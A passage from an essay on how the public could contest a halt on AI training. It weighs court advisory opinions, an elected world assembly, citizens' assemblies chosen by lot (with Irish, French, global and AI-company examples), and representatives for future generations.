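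Law students from Pacific islands used this route on climate change, starting a campaign in 2019 that Vanuatu took up. In March 2023 the General Assembly agreed without a vote to ask the court what international law requires of states. In July 2025 the judges unanimously advised that states have binding duties to protect the climate, and that breaking them can create a duty to make reparation. The opinion cannot force anyone to cut emissions, but courts and governments everywhere can cite it. The public in the third complaint could seek a similar opinion on whether continuing the halt was lawful, and the halting actor could not block the request by itself.

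An elected assembly would represent people more directly. Pettit mentions proposals for a second UN assembly, elected by the people of the world, and suggests that it could contest what the General Assembly and Security Council do. His model is the European Parliament, which can reject proposals from unelected officials. Its members came from national parliaments until voters first elected them directly in 1979, and a world assembly might also start with members of national parliaments.

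If seats in the assembly followed population, China and India would have more than a third of them, and many governments would not allow a free vote. Voters might also pay as little attention to the candidates as they do in many European elections. The assembly could still be useful during a halt if its job were to demand reasons, hold hearings and refer doubtful decisions to a tribunal. It should not set limits on training by majority vote, because majorities are prone to contradicting themselves.

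### Choosing people by lot

A citizens' assembly consists of ordinary people chosen by lottery instead of election. The most ambitious worldwide attempt was the Global Assembly on the climate and ecological crisis in 2021. The organisers picked 100 points on a world map at random, giving densely populated places a higher chance. Local organisations near each point recruited several candidates, and a second lottery chose among them so that the group would resemble humanity in age, sex and education. About a hundred people from 49 countries met online for more than 60 hours, with interpreters and local hosts who supplied internet connections. They presented a declaration at that year's climate conference in Glasgow. No government had promised to act on it, and it seems to have changed little in the negotiations.

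National citizens' assemblies have had more effect where somebody had to respond to them. In Ireland, 99 citizens and a judge considered the constitution's near-total ban on abortion in 2016 and 2017 and recommended ending it. Parliament called a referendum, and about two thirds of voters agreed in 2018. In France, President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a 150-member climate convention without filtering them. The convention made 149 proposals in 2020, but his government weakened or dropped many of them.

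AI companies have sponsored similar exercises. In late 2022 Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab brought together more than 6,000 people from 32 countries for an online discussion of bullying in virtual worlds. A forum on generative AI followed in 2023, with about 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Participants broadly accepted chatbots that remember past conversations and seem human, provided users knew. In 2025 the Stanford lab announced a forum on how AI agents should behave, with sponsors that included Cohere, Meta, Oracle and PayPal. Before the Paris AI summit that February, organisers also collected views from more than 10,000 people, though these were volunteers, not a random sample.

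These forums show that people with no technical training can discuss AI sensibly across languages. But the companies chose the questions and could ignore the answers. If the actor that imposed the halt convened its own assembly, it might ask people which exemptions they preferred but not whether the halt should continue.

The size of an assembly also matters. Suppose 55% of humanity would favour ending the halt after hearing the evidence. In a random assembly of 100, there is about a 13% chance that a majority would vote to keep the halt. With 1,000 members, the chance falls below one in a thousand. A country of twelve million people would have an 86% chance of having no members in the smaller assembly and a 23% chance in the larger one. A world assembly on the halt should therefore probably have at least a thousand members, working in small groups. It should hear the halting actor and its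 critics equally, and a tribunal rather than the halting actor should approve the question it votes on.

Even then, the assembly would only indicate what informed people were likely to think. It would not be a decision by humanity, and a 55% majority would be weak grounds for an irreversible step. Its verdict would be most useful as evidence for a forum at a scheduled review, and as a public signal to the many people with private doubts that others shared them.

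### People who cannot take part

Some people would be missing from every one of these bodies. Governments could keep their citizens out of an online assembly, and people who feared their government might stay silent even if they got in. Children would have no vote, though they would live under the halt the longest.

Future people can't speak for themselves, and both supporters and critics of the halt would claim to speak for them. Supporters would point out that nobody will be born after an extinction. Critics would reply that later generations may inherit an organisation nobody can remove, and diseases that better AI would have cured. A representative of future people could therefore reasonably take either side.

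A few countries have tried giving future generations a representative. Hungary's parliament created an ombudsman for them in 2007, but by 2012 the new constitution had reduced the post to a deputy ombudsman's. Wales has had a commissioner since 2016 who can review public bodies and make recommendations but cannot overrule them. In Germany, a lawsuit by living people helped future generations instead. In 2021 the constitutional court held that parts of the country's climate law threatened the young claimants' freedom by pushing too much of the burden of cutting emissions past 2030. Unborn people had no rights of their own in that case.

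A similar rule would suit a halt. Young people could challenge a decision because of how it would affect their freedom in thirty years, and a commissioner without a veto could argue on behalf of people not yet born. People alive at each later review should also be free to reject reasons their parents accepted.
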